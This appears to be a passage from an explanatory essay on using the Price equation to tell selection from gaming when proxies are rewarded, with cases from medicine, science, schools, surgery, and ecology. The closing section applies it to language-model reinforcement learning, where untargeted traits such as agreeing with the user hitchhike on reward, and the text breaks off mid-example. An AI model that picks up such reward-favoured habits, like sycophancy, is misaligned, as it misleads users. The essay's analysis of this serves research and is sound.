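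Even a clear reversal does not prove gaming, because doctors may have provided better care while they were paid for it, or may just have kept better records. Under the UK scheme, a patient with no recorded blood pressure counted as having uncontrolled blood pressure. A practice could therefore improve its score by recording more readings, without any change in its patients' health.

### An independent measure of the goal

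To tell real improvement from a wider gap, we need to measure the goal separately from the proxy, with a goal score for each unit at both dates. Without these scores, we can't calculate the gap or either of its terms. The goal measure should carry no reward and is best kept hidden from the units, since otherwise it could become another proxy.

A funder could have outside researchers try to replicate a random sample of each lab's findings. Each lab's score would be rough, but over many labs the errors would tend to cancel out in both terms of the Price equation, provided they were unrelated to which labs grew.

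The funder would have to include labs that later close. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* gives a well-known example of the problem with measuring only survivors. During the Second World War, analysts studied the damage to bombers that had returned from their missions. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended more armor where these bombers had the least damage, because planes hit there had mostly not returned. Similarly, if we measure only the labs that survive, we don't know the gaps of those that closed and can't calculate the selection term.

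Ho and colleagues report two outcomes that the UK scheme did not pay doctors for directly. The first is hospital admissions that good care by family doctors can prevent. For conditions in the scheme, these fell by 2.7% in the first year relative to admissions for other conditions. By the third year the relative fall was 7.7%, although other health policies may have contributed. The second is deaths from conditions in the scheme, which did not fall faster than expected from trends in comparable countries. The evidence is therefore mixed on how much patients' health improved along with the scores. Doctors may also have neglected other work, since indicators that never carried a payment declined slightly. Ho and colleagues recommend evaluating such schemes with independent measurements instead of the data that doctors submit for payment.

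A hidden measure reveals a gap between the proxy and the goal but not its cause, because labs that forgot a check and labs that dropped it on purpose could have identical scores on both.

### Behavior that depends on beliefs about the scoring

We can learn more about motives by comparing what the same unit does when it believes a score matters and when it believes the score doesn't. A lab that skips checks to increase its count has no reason to skip them in a study it believes no committee will see, whereas a lab that trusts its loose methods would use them in both cases.

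Ho and colleagues cite evidence of this kind. Blood pressure readings that counted towards doctors' payments were at the payment target and systematically lower than readings taken at times of year that did not count. Neither turnover among practices nor forgetfulness would explain this pattern.

Ideally, an experiment would randomly assign beliefs about the scoring, as researchers can do with language models. Records can also work if they cover both conditions and we know what the units believed in each. We still need to measure the goal in both conditions, because people may also do better work when they think it counts.

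A lab whose behavior doesn't depend on the scoring now may still have gamed it in the past. Shortcuts the lab once took to raise its count can become habits, and students can learn them without knowing why they began. To find that origin, we would need records from when the lab first changed its methods.

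## Simulated and computer-bred populations

Records of real labs rarely show why researchers changed their methods, but in a simulation the programmer decides what the labs can do. If simulated labs have no beliefs about rewards and cannot respond to them, any decline in their methods is agentless degradation rather than gaming. The programmer can also record every lab's ancestry, so the links between earlier and later labs are known with certainty.

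### A population of honest labs

Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation of this kind to test whether succession alone could make research worse. It contains 100 labs that never cheat, each with three traits that stay fixed for the lab's lifetime. Power is the probability that the lab's methods detect a true hypothesis. Effort, from 1 to 100, is the care a lab takes to avoid false positives. The replication rate is the share of projects that repeat published work.

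At each step, a lab starts a project with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

A lab with the minimum effort therefore starts a project at every step, while one with an effort of 75 starts about five in every eight steps. One new hypothesis in ten is true. The probability of a positive result is the lab's power if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, the probability is

power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

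Labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, so their false-positive rate is 0.8 / 16 = 5%. Journals publish every positive result but no negative results about new hypotheses.

After each round of research, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one with the most credit, which at first means the most publications. Each trait that can evolve has a 1% chance of mutating in the copy. Mutations are random in size and average zero, so a new lab is as likely to be more careful than its parent as less careful. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version 50 times for a million steps.

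Smaldino and McElreath began without replication. When power could evolve and effort could not, power rose until labs found support for every hypothesis they tested, so nine in ten published findings were false. They consider this case unrealistic because no lab could get away with such methods. They then fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve. Effort fell, and false findings became more common. We can calculate the advantage of low effort from the two formulas. The table gives one lab's expected results over 1,000 steps.

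| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 78 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 199 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 680 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

Careless labs also publish more true findings, because they finish more projects. If the goal is defined as the number of true findings per lab, the goal rises from 50 to 80 as effort falls from 75 to 1, while the gap between proxy and goal rises from 28 to 600. Readers are harmed because they can no longer trust a typical paper.

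### Selection and imperfect copying

In the Price equation for the labs' average effort, the within-unit term is about zero because mutations average zero, so selection accounts for nearly all of the decline. But the decline still depends on mutation, because all labs start with the same effort. Without mutation, selection would have no differences to act on and effort would stay at 75. So a cause can be necessary for a change even when its own term in the equation is zero.

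The within-unit term becomes positive when effort gets close to its minimum of 1. The program resets any lower value to 1, so mutations near the minimum raise effort on average. Average effort stops falling when this increase balances the effect of selection.

The split also depends on which trait we follow. A lab with an effort of 5 has a false-positive rate of 40%. If its two successors have efforts of 4 and 6, their average effort is still 5, but their false-positive rates are 44.4% and 36.4%, which average 40.4%. Random copying errors therefore add slightly to the within-unit term for the false-positive rate even when they add nothing to the term for effort.

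### Replication and a coding error

Smaldino and McElreath next allowed labs to repeat one another's work, under conditions that strongly favored careful research. Journals published every replication, and each earned half a point, compared with one point for a new finding. A lab lost 100 points if its finding failed to replicate. Effort still collapsed, and even forcing labs to devote half of their projects to replication only slowed the decline.

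To find out why, they compared careful and careless labs in a simpler version of the program without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs scored higher on average, but the highest-scoring labs were careless ones that happened to avoid a failed replication. The main program copies the best of ten labs, so a few lucky careless labs can leave more successors than the careful majority.

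In the original runs, the replication rate rose from 1% to about 8%, which Smaldino and McElreath attributed to weak selection. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and got a different result. They traced the difference to a coding error. The original program used the initial rate of 1% for every lab when choosing projects, so a lab's own rate could not affect its success. The average rose because rates could not go below zero, which cut off large downward mutations but not large upward ones. Smaldino and McElreath had mistaken within-unit change for selection, and calculating the two terms of the Price equation would probably have exposed the error.

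In the corrected model, the replication rate climbs to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then falls. At first, testing a new hypothesis produces a paper only 12.5% of the time, so the guaranteed half point for a replication is worth more on average. Once effort reaches its minimum, a new hypothesis produces a paper 68% of the time and becomes the better choice, ignoring penalties for failed replications. Kohrt and colleagues found that replication initially speeds up the loss of effort, because careless replications are quicker and count as much as careful ones. The false-positive rate still ends at about 67%. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their original conclusions.

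### Models with other rules

*Open science and modified funding lotteries* adds grants to the model and removes the link between care and speed, so careless labs gain only by getting more positive results. Funding the labs with the most publications leads to a runaway increase in false discoveries. A lottery among all labs slows the increase, but the final result is no better because labs with many papers still leave the most successors. A lottery limited to labs with a false-positive rate below about 30% often cuts the share of false discoveries by 60% compared with an open lottery. However, the simulated funder knows each lab's true false-positive rate, while a real funder would have to estimate it from another proxy, which labs could game.

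Publishing negative results also improves labs' methods, but not by much unless negative results count almost as much as positive ones. If journals publish everything, a high false-positive rate no longer brings extra papers, so the selection term for it disappears. Peer review that catches most errors improves the published literature, but labs' methods remain poor because labs that submit more positive results still publish more. A survey of published papers could therefore miss a decline in the quality of the research behind them.

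Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, question whether the decline is inevitable. In their model, careful labs also choose better hypotheses. With effort e, the probability that a lab's hypothesis is true is

[0.01 + 0.25(e − 1)] / e

The chance that a lab's hypothesis is true is 1% at minimum effort and approaches 25% as effort increases. In the simulations, methods collapse if this chance is fixed at either 1% or 25% for all hypotheses. When labs have to work to find the better hypotheses, effort rises instead and false positives stay rare. A lab that becomes slightly less careful chooses worse hypotheses, but its tests are still strict enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less.

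The starting conditions determine whether the population reaches the good outcome or the bad one. The good outcome also depends on methods changing in small steps. By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, a lab with fully developed methods and no extra effort would get a positive result from every test, while a very careful lab would get one from fewer than three in ten. Selection would favor a lab that abandoned care altogether, even though it works against labs that become slightly less careful.

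Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, also find two stable outcomes in a model where reviewers adapt as well. A share x of authors aim mainly at acceptance, while the rest do exploratory research. A share y of reviews rely on superficial signs of quality, while the rest are careful. The extra payoffs from aiming at acceptance and from reviewing superficially are

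authors: a + by

reviewers: c + kx

Here a and c are negative, while b and k are positive and large enough to make each payoff positive when x and y reach 1. If a is −1 and b is 2, for example, aiming at acceptance has a positive payoff once more than half of reviews are superficial. A large number of such papers increases reviewers' workload, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive. Temporary support for careful reviewing can have a lasting effect if it moves the population past the boundary between the two outcomes. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and do not forecast what any real conference will do.

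This model allows for gaming, since it defines some authors as aiming for acceptance. Its equations describe how practices gain and lose share, so all of the change is selection if practices are the units. If authors are the units, an author who switches from exploratory work to aiming for acceptance adds to the within-unit term.

### Programs that grow without a reward for length

Computer scientists also breed solutions to practical problems. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, picks parents from the high scorers, and forms new candidates by mixing and mutating them. The usual explanation for its success was John Holland's schema theorem, which shows that patterns found in above-average candidates tend to become more common. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, argues that this theorem does not show how well an algorithm is performing.

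Suppose candidates average 5 points and their chosen parents average 8, but mixing scrambles the parents so badly that the offspring average 5 again. In the Price equation, the selection term is +3 and the within-unit term is −3, so the search makes no progress even though selection is working. Altenberg concludes that performance depends on the relation between parents' scores and those of their offspring, especially how often parents produce offspring better than any found so far.

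Genetic programming applies the same method to computer programs. Evolved programs often grow much longer over the generations, even when length doesn't count toward the score. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, studied this growth in programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food and score points for the food it eats. They compared ordinary runs with runs in which the score didn't affect which programs became parents, and found that the tendency to grow came from selection on the score.

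New programs form when two parents exchange pieces. One gains what the other loses, so average length stays about the same and the within-unit term for length is close to zero. Growth in average length comes from the selection term, because longer programs leave more offspring. Langdon and Poli explain that improvements eventually become rare, so most successful new programs merely match their parents. These programs tend to be long because there are many more long ways than short ways to write a program with a given behavior. Nordin and Banzhaf (1995), in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, instead emphasize that inactive code can protect a program's working parts during exchanges. Both explanations are compatible with a positive selection term, so the Price equation does not show which is right.

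Length is a hitchhiking trait here, meaning that it spreads because it accompanies what is rewarded, though the reward does not target it. Language models' answers can also grow longer during reinforcement learning that does not directly reward length.

Selection does not always favor length. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, studied self-copying programs in a virtual world called Avida. Extra instructions bring no direct benefit or harm there, but a longer program has more places where a mutation can do harm. Insertions were ten times as common as deletions, yet average length fell at first. Averaged over 14,000 generations, the selection term for length was slightly negative and the within-unit term slightly positive.

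They also followed two traits in a population of 400 programs, each fixed at 100 instructions. The first was the amount of information a program contained about its environment, estimated by testing which instructions could be changed without lowering its fitness. The selection term was positive on average, because programs with more information left more offspring. The within-unit term was negative, because most mutations destroyed information. The second trait was the difference in frequency between two instructions that had no effect on success, and both of its terms were close to zero. A neutral trait like this is a useful control because it shows how large the terms can become by chance.

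The two sides of the equation did not match exactly in these experiments. Mirmomeni and colleagues suspect the small population was responsible, but the Price equation is exact for populations of any size. The mismatch more likely comes from how they recorded or matched parents and offspring, which was complicated because generations overlapped.

### Music bred by its listeners

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of music by public choice*, let human listeners do the selecting. Their program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 loops of sound. Each loop lasted eight seconds, according to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*. Listeners heard a batch of 20 and rated each loop on a five-point scale, from loops they couldn't stand to loops they loved. The top ten in a batch became parents. The program paired them, mixed their musical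 elements, added random mutations and replaced the whole batch with 20 new loops. The experiment ran for 2,513 generations with 6,931 listeners.

Listeners later rated loops from different generations side by side. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then leveled off. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, both associated with higher appeal, leveled off at about the same time. The researchers estimated which combination of the two would be most appealing and found that the loops had not reached it.

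Improvement can stop in two ways. The selection term can shrink to zero, because listeners no longer favor some loops over others or because the loops have become too similar. Or selection can continue while the new loops lose what made their parents appealing. If we credit half of each new loop to each parent, and all pairs have equally many offspring, the top ten loops in a batch have a relative fitness of 2 and the others have zero. The selection term is then the average appeal of the top ten minus the average of the batch. If these averages are 3.4 and 3.0, selection adds 0.4. If the new loops again average 3.0, the within-unit term is −0.4 and the music does not improve, although listeners are choosing as carefully as before.

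MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation to distinguish these possibilities and attributed the plateau mostly to less faithful transmission. Good loops may have depended on structures that mutation easily damaged. Mixing two parents could also separate elements that worked well together, an explanation that the biologist Chris Adami favored in a commentary summarized by the BEACON Center. This diagnosis suggests changing how the program mixes and mutates loops instead of recruiting more discerning listeners.

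### Applying the results to real institutions

A decline can occur in a model without gaming, but real scientists may still be gaming metrics. *The scientific game* (2026) describes how intense competition can turn research into a contest to maximize metrics. It cites work by Fong and Wilhite, who link pressure to publish with unnecessary citations and honorary authorship.

The models also assume a particular way of copying. Selection accounts for nearly all the loss of effort in the lab model because the programmers made the copying errors average zero. Real students may consistently simplify their mentors' methods, or improve them. The music experiment has the same problem. According to a commentary cited in *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, real music changes through its makers' guided transformations, not through random mutation. We would have to measure the within-unit term in a real population,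 because in a simulation it only reflects the programmers' assumptions about copying.

Simulated steps do not correspond to years either, so the models cannot show whether selection works fast enough to explain a decline within a few decades. They do predict that labs will produce more papers as their methods get worse. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) tested a version of this prediction. The main analysis follows about 90,000 researchers at Western institutions through their first ten years of publishing. Between those who started in 1996–1999 and those who started in 2011–2014, the average number of papers rose by 22% to 46%, depending on the field, but the number of authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the change in output per researcher ranged from −9% to +8%, and no field showed an increase that held up across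 different methods of analysis.

Larger teams may therefore explain much of the rise in publication counts, including the rise among newly hired French biologists. This weakens the case that researchers are publishing more by cutting corners, at least in the five scientific and medical fields that Leibel studied. It does not rule out selection for poor methods, because each paper may now require more work, which could hide a loss of care. Publication lists also don't show which findings hold up or which students inherited whose methods. Leibel's main sample leaves out everyone who stopped publishing within ten years, so it cannot show how they differed from those who stayed.

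## Records of schools, hospitals, animals and online communities

Biologists have better records of some wild animals than anyone has of scientific labs. They can weigh the same individuals every year and record which young belong to which mother, so they can calculate the terms of the Price equation from observation. Records of human institutions rarely show who copied whom, but some cover schools and hospitals before and after a score began to matter, so we can check them for signs of gaming.

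### The shrinking sheep of St Kilda

The wild Soay sheep on Hirta, an island in Scotland's St Kilda archipelago, shrank over about 20 years. We would expect them to get bigger, because heavier lambs survive better there and body weight is partly heritable. In *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda*, Ozgul, Tuljapurkar and colleagues (2009) split the yearly change in the females' average August weight. Lambs became about 90 g lighter each year, and adults in their prime about 120 g lighter.

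Their version of the Price equation measures selection among sheep of the same age and treats changes in the population's mix of ages separately. These are the average contributions:

| Source of change | Grams per year |
|---|---|
| Growth of surviving sheep | +1,056 |
| Change in the mix of ages, through reproduction | +659 |
| Change in the mix of ages, through survival | +251 |
| Better survival of heavier sheep of the same age | +153 |
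| More offspring for heavier sheep of the same age | +32 |
| Difference between lambs and their mothers | −2,220 |
| Link between that difference and litter size | −12 |
| Total | −81 |

The largest term arises mostly because lambs are not fully grown. In August a lamb weighs 12 to 15 kg and an adult 22 to 25 kg. New lambs therefore lower the average, and the growth of older animals raises it again.

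The ordinary two-term equation would also count changes in the mix of ages as selection, because adults are heavier than lambs and contribute more sheep to next year's population. The selection term would then be +1,095 g and the within-unit term −1,176 g. The narrower figure of 153 + 32 = 185 g is more useful for judging whether a sheep benefits from being large for its age.

Selection of 185 g a year should still have made the sheep bigger. To find out why it did not, Ozgul and colleagues compared mothers and daughters at the same age. In their first August, daughters weighed about 150 g less than their mothers had. This difference cancels most of the selection, leaving at most 35 g a year for evolution toward larger size. The main reason for the shortfall is that ewes under four years old tend to bear daughters lighter than they themselves were at birth, probably because the mothers are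 still growing. Some of the shortfall could be regression to the mean, as with the lucky parents in the model of Talyigás and colleagues, since lambs that live to become mothers are heavier than average. But regression to the mean would not explain why the shortfall depends on the mother's age.

The young mothers explain why the sheep did not get bigger, but the sheep shrank because their growth slowed over the years. The contribution of growth between a sheep's first and second August fell by about 93 g a year, and faster growth in the following year made up only part of the loss. Ozgul and colleagues attribute the slowdown to milder winters and crowding. Small, slow-growing lambs that would once have died now survive. They lower the average growth rate and add to the population, and lambs grow more slowly when the island is crowded.

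The growth term therefore depends on which sheep survive as well as how each one grows. Because it covers only survivors, it can fall when more slow growers survive, even if every lamb grows exactly as it would have before. The four-labs example has the same overlap between the two causes, Cov(w, Δz). A funder who rescued struggling labs could lower the average improvement among surviving labs without making any lab improve less.

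Several terms need weights for the same animal in successive catches, and even these records have gaps, so the calculated changes do not match the observed ones exactly. The selection terms are also specific to the period studied. *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size* reports that all the sheep on Hirta descend from 107 that people moved there in 1932. During the uncrowded decades that followed, selection probably favored sheep that bred much earlier.

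Biologists have used the same method for red deer and yellow-bellied marmots, according to *The evolution of labile traits in sex‐ and age‐structured populations*. *Climate warming and Bergmann's rule through time* reports that growth rates explained 52% of the marmots' increase in size and selection only 3%, though some evolution remains possible. In both species, someone who knew only that size was heritable and that the average had changed might have greatly overestimated the effect of selection.

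### Minecraft servers, Wikipedia articles and word forms

Applications to human institutions have had to use much weaker data. In *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) studied servers for the video game Minecraft. Each server is an online community, and its administrators set many of its rules by installing add-on programs. Some of these rules are administrative, meaning that they strengthen the administrators' control over players.

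The units are servers, and a unit's value is the administrative share of its rules. Its fitness is the growth of its share of all active players. Zhong and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from 23 dates, which gave

Δz̄ = 0.117 × Var(z) − 3.602

Servers with a larger share of administrative rules tended to gain players (a positive selection term), but administrators tended to reduce that share (a negative within-unit term). The two coefficients don't show which term was larger, because the selection term also depends on the variance, which changes from month to month. For rules that help administrators broadcast information, the slope was 0.147 and the within-unit term did not differ significantly from zero. For rules about communication among players and rules about trade, neither term differed significantly from zero.

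Zhong and colleagues call the second term "stochastic", but it includes deliberate decisions by administrators as well as blind imitation. They also omit relative fitness from this term, assuming that rule changes are unrelated to growth. This is doubtful, since an administrator may well add rules because a server is filling up. They acknowledge a similar problem with the selection term, since administrative rules may attract players, or growing communities may need more such rules.

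The sample is the larger weakness. Zhong and colleagues began with 370,000 servers and ended with fewer than 15,000. The servers they dropped included about 70,000 that lasted less than a month. Failure is part of selection, so removing the quickest failures could change the selection term considerably. They also could not tell which new servers had copied which old ones.

In *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, Ren and He (2023) followed 910 Wikipedia articles about aquarium fish for 163 weeks. They asked whether an article's success depends more on its content, such as its length and number of references, or on its position in the network of editors who work on several articles. They grouped the articles by shared traits in 21 ways and treated each group as a unit. They equated fitness with success, which roughly means that people read, remember and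 use an article. For each grouping, they calculated only the selection term for fitness itself, which depends on the variance in fitness. They found no significant difference between content traits and network traits.

Ren and He's method does not estimate the within-unit term, which they leave out because digital copies are nearly free of errors. But editors also rewrite articles on purpose, which changes the articles' traits even when copying is exact. The method also measures only how unequal the groups' success was, not whether that inequality made a trait such as length more common. An earlier study of eight online and economic networks concluded that network traits identify stronger selection than content traits. Ren and He reanalyzed its results and found that about three-quarters of the comparisons were not statistically significant.

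Language seems a better case, because people learn words from one another and sometimes make mistakes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* (Gong, Shuai and colleagues, 2012) applies the equation to simulated rather than real speech. Each of 100 simulated speakers has a store of word forms. A speaker produces a form at random from the store, and the listener adds copies of it to their own. The units are individual copies of a form, and fitness is the number of copies each one leaves. In one small example, two speakers together hold three copies of an old form, with a value of 1, and two of a new form, with a value of 2. The listener hears the new form and adds two copies of it because it has more prestige. The average value rises from 7/5 to 11/7, and all of the increase of 6/35, or about 0.17, comes from selection.

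In the full simulations, the selection term was consistently positive when one form had more prestige and varied around zero when neither did. Gong and colleagues then gave each new copy a 2% chance of turning into the other form. This made the within-unit term consistently negative, though smaller in magnitude than the selection term. Errors were equally likely in either direction, but listeners added more copies of the prestigious form, so more of those copies turned into the other. To apply this method to real speech, linguists would need to know whom each speaker had learned a form from.

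### Schools that changed who took the test

Unlike these communities, American schools had an official score they could inflate once states began to judge them by pupils' test results. A school could raise its average by leaving out its weakest pupils, just as the dean left out the weakest lab.

Florida introduced a new test in the 1996–97 school year. Pupils with certain disabilities did not count toward a school's results, and schools had some discretion over which pupils were classified as having them. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) uses records from six large counties for 1991–92 to 1998–99, with over four million yearly observations of individual pupils. It compares each pupil's classification before and after the test began, so fixed differences between pupils cannot explain the results.

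After the test was introduced, pupils were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have a label that exempted them, compared with an average rate of 8.9%. This figure probably overstates the test's effect, because labels were already becoming more common. The raw rate averaged about 8% in the five years before the test and 10% in the three years after. When Figlio and Getzler allowed for separate trends among richer and poorer pupils, the rise was 0.9 points for pupils who did not qualify for free school lunches and 3.9 points larger for those who did. In the two counties that also had earlier test scores, the extra rise for poorer pupils was only 1.6 points.

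The timing within pupils' school careers is more convincing evidence. Fourth grade was the first grade in which scores had consequences for schools. The table shows how many pupils eligible for free lunches received an exempting label as they moved up a grade.

| Move | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| First to second grade | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Second to third | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Third to fourth | 3.3% | 3.8% |
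| Fourth to fifth | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Only the move into fourth grade shows a significant rise, and only for poorer pupils, who tend to score lower. Among pupils who already had a disability label or later received one, those with low math scores also became more likely to switch from a category that counted to one that did not. A general increase in diagnosis would not easily explain this pattern. The records do not show what any teacher intended, so the evidence for gaming is that the labels match the incentive.

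With pupils as the units, this gaming belongs in the selection term. An exempt pupil has a relative fitness of zero, and the others gain share. If a school exempts a fraction x of its tested pupils, and their average score is e, the average rises by

Cov(w, z) = x / (1 − x) × (z̄ − e)

Suppose eight of a school's ten pupils score 70 on a test and two score 40, so the average is 64. Exempting one of the weaker pupils raises the average by (0.1 / 0.9) × 24, or about 2.7 points, although no pupil's score has changed. If the remaining nine pupils also gain one point each, for any reason, the within-unit term is 1 with pupils as the units. With schools as the units, both changes would fall into the within-unit term, and we could not separate the effect of the exemption from the pupils' gains.

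The formula also shows that moderate exclusion has a limited effect on an average. If a school exempts 5% of its pupils, and those pupils average one standard deviation below the mean, the school's average rises by about 0.05 standard deviations. Exclusion could matter more to a school that narrowly misses a required pass rate. Figlio and Getzler found more reclassification in high-poverty schools, which were in greater danger of failing.

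The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required schools to count pupils with disabilities as a separate group. That group had to reach the same minimum pass rate as every other group or reduce its share of failing pupils by a tenth in a year. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then add relatively strong pupils, such as good students with mild dyslexia, to the group. If the disability group averages 40 and the other pupils average 70, moving a pupil who scores 60 into the disability group raises both averages but leaves the school's overall average unchanged.

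Figlio and Getzler report that Cullen and Reback found similar behavior in Texas, using sharp steps in the rewards for schools to show that schools responded to incentives to shape the pool of tested pupils. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* describes Chicago as the first large urban district with a comprehensive accountability system. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002) found that teachers there placed more pupils in special education and held more back before they reached the tested grade. Teachers also shifted time from science and social studies to the subjects that counted. Chicago's scores rose largely because of test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils, and there was no comparable gain on a state exam that carried no consequences. The within-unit term therefore also contained inflated scores, and correcting the averages for exclusion would not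 have removed all the effects of gaming.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These report cards adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that are missing from the data. In a survey, 63% of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

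Earlier studies had found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York and concluded that care had improved. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) pointed out that these studies covered only patients who had the operation. They also followed all elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can turn down bypass patients but have little influence over who has a heart attack. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994, and measured how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year.

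| Change relative to other states | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending in the year before | −3.9% | +3.4% |
| Deaths within a year | −1.17 points | +0.45 points |
| Readmission with heart failure within a year | +0.14 points | +0.50 points |

Bypass patients were increasingly healthy before treatment, while heart attack patients were not. Surgeons operated on more heart attack patients, but the entire increase was among those who had not been in hospital in the previous year.

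We can apply the Price equation to surgery by treating all eligible patients as the earlier population and those who have surgery as the later one, as Price did with students who enter and complete a course. Suppose that 80 of 100 eligible patients have a 5% risk of dying after surgery and the other 20 have a 20% risk, so the average risk is 8%. If surgeons operate on half of each group, the expected death rate is also 8%. If they instead operate on 45 low-risk and 5 high-risk patients, it falls to 6.5%. The selection term of −1.5 percentage points accounts for the whole drop, with no change in the surgeons' skill.

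Dranove and colleagues attribute the observed fall in deaths after surgery to this shift toward healthier patients. Their evidence that surgeons became more selective is strong, but it does not show that selection accounts for the whole fall of 1.17 points. The fall was still about one point after they adjusted for whether patients had been in hospital the year before, so if selection explains the whole fall, it must mostly involve differences that their data do not record. That is plausible, because surgeons could select patients on those differences without the report cards adjusting for them. The death rate among all heart attack patients does not settle whether surgery also improved, because only 16% of elderly heart attack patients had bypass surgery in 1994. A real improvement of 1.17 points would have reduced the death rate of the whole group by less than 0.2 points, which is too small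 a change for the study to detect reliably.

The evidence of harm is clearer among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital in the previous year. Their readmissions with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. They were also less likely to receive angioplasty, another treatment for blocked arteries. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least at first. They also found some benefits, as readmissions with heart failure fell slightly among healthier patients and more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Their data cover at most the first few years of each program, too short a time for many poor surgeons to leave the profession or many better ones to enter it.

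### Pupils who disappear and goals that nobody measured

The bypass study was possible because insurance claims also covered heart attack patients who did not have surgery. Schools' records are less complete. *Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) found that sharp increases in the number of Texas ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school were associated with higher tenth-grade test scores. A pupil who disappears may have dropped out or moved to another school. Both affect the school's average in the same way, but anyone judging the school needs to know which happened.

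Earlier scores for the missing pupils would be enough to separate selection from change within pupils. Suppose 100 ninth-graders average 60 points, ten of them disappear from the records, and the other 90 average 65 a year later. If the ten had averaged 40, the other 90 must have averaged about 62.2 in ninth grade, so selection accounts for about 2.2 points of the five-point rise, and learning or test preparation for about 2.8. If the ten had averaged 60, the selection term would be zero. Without ninth-grade scores for either the missing pupils or the 90 who stayed, the averages are consistent with either case.

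Even complete records of the scores do not directly measure the goal. The Minecraft study measured growth in membership, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge may be a poor guide to whether players enjoy a server. For schools, the usual check is a second test without consequences. In Texas, as in Chicago, gains on the official test did not appear on such a test. But the second test is also a proxy, and pupils may try less hard on it.

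Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* describes a later study that followed Texas pupils into adulthood. Pupils in schools at risk of failing the minimum standard became more likely to graduate from a four-year college and earned more at age 25. Schools that were already doing well and hoped for a higher rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low-scoring pupils, who were later less likely to finish college and earned less. The same accountability system thus appears to have produced real improvement in some schools and harmful exclusion in others, and it took years of college and earnings records to distinguish the two.

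## How untargeted traits spread during reinforcement learning

Training a language model can produce almost all the data the Price equation requires, whereas school and hospital records have gaps. Developers can save a copy of the model after every update and calculate how probable any given answer was before and after it. Comparing the two probabilities gives the answer's relative fitness. Developers can therefore track traits that nobody set out to change, such as a habit of agreeing with the user.

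### Learning from groups of answers

A language model writes text in small pieces, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. The text it starts from, such as a question, is the prompt, and its complete answer is the output. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible outputs for each prompt. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, a program or another model gives each output a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

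GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of about 1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

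### Outputs as a population

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation to this process. Their units are pairs of a prompt and an output. A pair's share, q, is the probability of drawing that prompt and then getting that output. Its relative fitness, w, is its share after an update divided by its share before. Its value, z, is a trait score, such as 1 if the answer opens with a greeting and 0 if it doesn't. The equation follows from these definitions just as it did for the labs:

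Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Each output is its own successor, just as an apple moved from the shop to the basket is still the same apple. Every output that is possible after the update must therefore have been possible before it, or it would have no ancestor.

Suppose the reward for one question depends only on whether the answer is correct, and an update changes the probabilities as follows:

| Output | Old probability | New probability | Relative fitness |
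|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a greeting | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Correct, no greeting | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, with a greeting | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, no greeting | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

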